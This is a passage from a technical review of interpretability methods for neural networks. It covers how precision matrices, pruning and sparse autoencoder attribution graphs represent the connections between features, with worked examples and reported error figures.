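Putting both layers in the graph removes these edges but adds others. Loh and Bühlmann (2013), in *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation*, study models in which each variable is a weighted sum of earlier ones plus independent noise. For variables j and k, with j earlier, the precision matrix has the entry

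Θⱼₖ = −Bⱼₖ/σₖ² + Σ BⱼₗBₖₗ/σₗ²,

where Bⱼₖ is the weight from j to k, σₖ² is the noise variance of k, and the sum runs over every variable l later than k. The first term is the computed edge. The second joins j and k if some later variable reads both, even when j and k are independent. A feature that reads ten earlier ones therefore joins all 45 pairs of them, barring exact cancellation. The result doesn't require Gaussian noise.

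Selecting inputs where a later feature is active has a similar effect. Independent features that feed into the later feature become dependent among those inputs, as French and baking do among texts that mention brioche.

Dense computation doesn't imply dependence either. If z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussian features with equal variance, then z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ are also independent, even though both are computed from z₁ and z₂.

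### Fill-in from pruning

Computed graphs are often too large to read. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a typical graph has about a thousand nodes and on the order of 100,000 edges before pruning. Removing nodes brings back the earlier problem of hidden variables, because a removed node may have carried an effect from one remaining node to another.

In a linear graph, let Aᵢⱼ be the weight from node j to node i, and let e contain each node's input from outside the graph. Let O be the set of nodes to keep and H the set to remove.

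1. The removed nodes satisfy x_H = A_HO x_O + A_HH x_H + e_H. Solving for them gives x_H = (I − A_HH)⁻¹(A_HO x_O + e_H).
2. The remaining nodes satisfy x_O = A_OO x_O + A_OH x_H + e_O. Substituting for x_H leaves an equation in which the weights among them are

   Ã = A_OO + A_OH (I − A_HH)⁻¹ A_HO.

3. The inverse equals I + A_HH + A_HH² + …, so the second term adds up every path that runs through removed nodes only.

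These weights preserve the total effect of every remaining node on every other. I − Ã is the Schur complement of I − A, so the algebra is the same as before. Sturma and Drton (2025), in *Trek-Based Parameter Identification for Linear Causal Models With Arbitrarily Structured Latent Variables*, call the new weights semi-direct effects. In their example, traffic affects carbon monoxide readings only through unobserved air pollution, so the semi-direct effect is the product of two weights. They need special conditions to recover such effects from covariances, but an analyst of a neural network can calculate them from the weights.

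In a four-node example, "golden retriever" feeds into "dog" with weight 0.8 and directly into "wolf" with weight −0.4, and "dog" feeds into "pet" and "wolf" with weight 0.5 each. When the analyst removes "dog", the formula adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each of the weights from "golden retriever" to "pet" and "wolf".

| Effect of "golden retriever" on | Total effect in the full graph | After pruning with the formula | After deleting "dog" |
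|---|---|---|---|
| "pet" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "wolf" | −0.4 + 0.4 = 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

The formula adds an edge to "pet" that was not in the original graph and removes the true edge to "wolf". Simple deletion keeps only true edges but gets both total effects wrong.

Removing a node with p inputs and q outputs can create up to pq edges. With ten of each, up to 100 edges replace the original 20. Skipping a layer has the same effect. If each feature takes input from ten features in the previous layer, it can depend on up to 100 features two layers back.

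Pruning also leaves the term A_OH(I − A_HH)⁻¹e_H, which contains outside influences on the removed nodes. If texts about other breeds give "dog" an outside input of variance 1, half of that input reaches "pet" and half reaches "wolf", which adds 0.25 to their covariance. No directed edge between the remaining nodes accounts for this added covariance.

Pruning methods use path sums mainly to decide what to delete. *SCAN* (2026) adds up the attributions along all paths, keeps the most influential edges until they account for a chosen share of the total, and discards the rest. *DifFRACT* divides the absolute value of each edge's weight by the sum of the absolute values for all edges into the same node, then scores each node by its total influence on a target. In the example, the direct path from "golden retriever" to "wolf" scores 0.44 and the path through "dog" scores 0.56. The total is 1,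 although the true total effect is zero because the two paths cancel. The score is sensible for finding nodes that take part in a computation, but it doesn't predict the effect of changing a node.

### How sparse the connections are

An early attempt to find sparse connections assumed that a network has no more features than dimensions. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argued that removing redundant directions from a network's activations and gradients should make the remaining features interact more sparsely. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Local Interaction Basis*. At each layer, they found the principal components, rescaled them to equal variance, and rotated them to align with the directions that most affect the next layer. They then measured interactions with integrated gradients,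 which average a derivative over a range of activation strengths.

The method worked on a small image classifier, which kept its accuracy with only about 25 connections between each pair of layers. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1, only slightly more than with plain principal components. In a layer of 768 directions, the remaining 5% to 20% would still give each direction about 40 to 150 inputs. The directions were also no easier to interpret. The researchers suspected that the assumption of no superposition was wrong for language models.

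The local interaction basis also shows that one kind of sparsity can occur without the other. Its features are uncorrelated within each layer by construction, so their precision matrix has no edges, even in GPT-2 Small, where the computed connections remained dense.

Marks and colleagues used SAE latents instead, and looked for the circuit, the part of the network that matters for one task. Their main test was subject–verb agreement, as in choosing "has" or "have" after "the secretaries near the cars". They set every node outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the full model's performance remained. About 100 nodes in the 70-million-parameter Pythia and 500 in Gemma 2 2B accounted for most of the performance. When the nodes were neurons, it took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half.

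This comparison makes the SAEs look better than they are, because the circuits also include nodes for the SAEs' reconstruction errors, each of which is a whole vector. Removing the error nodes for the network's main activation stream severely disrupted the model. The test also left the first third of each circuit intact, since early nodes mostly respond to specific words. And a small circuit for one task doesn't show that each feature has few inputs overall, because other tasks may use other connections.

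Farnik, Lawson and colleagues address this in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) by training for sparse connections across all inputs. They train one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and penalize the derivatives between their latents. Each SAE has 32 active latents per token, so at most 1,024 derivatives are nonzero for each token. The penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives and made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the latents were about as interpretable as before.

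As a control, they repeated the training on networks with random weights. The derivatives were sparser in the trained networks, and the penalty also helped more there, which suggests that the sparsity comes partly from what the networks learn. A derivative measures only the effect of a small change, but for 97.7% of the pairs tested it also closely predicted the effect of lowering a latent by 1, which is large given that the median value was 2.5. However, the method covers only one MLP at a time, and it makes derivatives small rather than exactly zero.

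A stricter approach builds the limit into the model. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with transcoders and traces how their units affect one another on a given prompt. Researchers can train such transcoders with a mask that permanently removes most connections, so each unit reads from the same limited set of earlier units on every input. An early experiment on the 70-million-parameter Pythia kept a median of about 100 connections per unit, and many of them looked interpretable. But reconstruction was poor and many units were never active, even in comparison models without the mask, so the experiment is weak evidence about how sparse the connections could be.

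The size of a computed graph also depends on how strictly the pruning is tested. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares pruning for a specific prediction with and without the requirement that the prediction hold under adversarially chosen changes to the components outside the graph. Pruning without this requirement gives far smaller graphs that often look interpretable, but they may leave out components that the prediction depends on.

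### Latents that switch on or off

A derivative between SAE latents can be exact and still predict the effect of an intervention badly. In a TopK SAE, only the k latents with the highest scores are active. If an intervention at the previous layer raises a latent's score past the cut-off, that latent jumps from zero to a substantial value, and another drops to zero. The usual attribution graph contains only the latents that were active beforehand, so it misses the jump and underestimates the drop.

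Li measured how often this happens in five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. In 74% to 89% of cases, setting one active latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer. When it did, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change. Li therefore proposes a margin graph, which adds the predicted change to every latent's score and then selects the top k again. The table shows the median error relative to the true change, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

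| SAE pair and intervention | Usual graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, latent set to zero | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK, latent reduced by 10% | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| ReLU, latent set to zero | 0.075 | 0.022 |

A ReLU SAE keeps every latent with a positive score, so a latent that switches on starts near zero instead of jumping. The much lower error for the ReLU pair suggests that most of the problem comes from the TopK rule, not the network. These results are compatible with those of Farnik and colleagues, who tested derivatives between latents that were already active.

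A test on the network's output supports the same interpretation. Li inserted each graph's predicted latents into the 70-million-parameter Pythia and compared the resulting shift between singular and plural verbs with the true one. Although the margin graph better predicts what the SAE will show, its mean error in this test was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The latents that switch on or off imply a larger change in the activations than actually occurs, and a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess.

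The cut-off also makes graphs harder to reproduce. Li trained SAEs with different random seeds and tried to rebuild one SAE's graph from combinations of another's latents. This recovered 85% of the graph with all of the second SAE's latents, but only 47% with just its active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cut-off reversed 73% of that drop. So two graphs can have different edges because a latent is just above the cut-off in one SAE and just below it in the other.

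### Hidden causes and missing steps

Methods that compute edges from the network itself don't assume conditional independence, although some use covariances for other purposes.

| Method | Source of the edges | Relies on conditional independence? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision matrix over several layers | covariances | yes |
| Local interaction basis | integrated gradients | no, but it uses covariances to choose directions |
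| Sparse feature circuits | interventions, approximated by gradients | no |
| Jacobian SAEs and margin graphs | derivatives | no |
| Transcoder graphs | weights and activity | no |

Using derivatives to find edges protects against false edges from hidden common causes. Suppose the topic of a text makes two features more likely, one at each of two consecutive layers, but the network doesn't use the first feature to compute the second. If the topic is unrecorded, the features' covariance may suggest an edge, but the derivative of the second with respect to the first is zero.

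Computed graphs have no such protection when the missing feature is a step in the computation. Suppose five breed features feed into "dog", and "dog" feeds into four later features, but the SAE at the middle layer has no latent for "dog". The consequences depend on how the analyst treats the middle layer:

- If the graph skips that layer, the nine true connections become up to 20 direct ones.
- If the graph passes effects only through the SAE's latents, the part that "dog" carried is lost.
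- If the graph has a node for the SAE's reconstruction error, as in the circuits of Marks and colleagues, that node can carry the effect. The graph gains no false edges between latents, but part of the computation runs through a node that nobody can interpret.

Li found that the latents alone can miss much of an intervention's effect. When Li predicted the effect two layers later by passing the intervention through the middle SAE's latents, the error was 0.884 with the usual graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, hardly better than predicting no change. The error was 0.053 when Li instead followed the derivative through the network's own activations, which include whatever the middle SAE fails to reconstruct.
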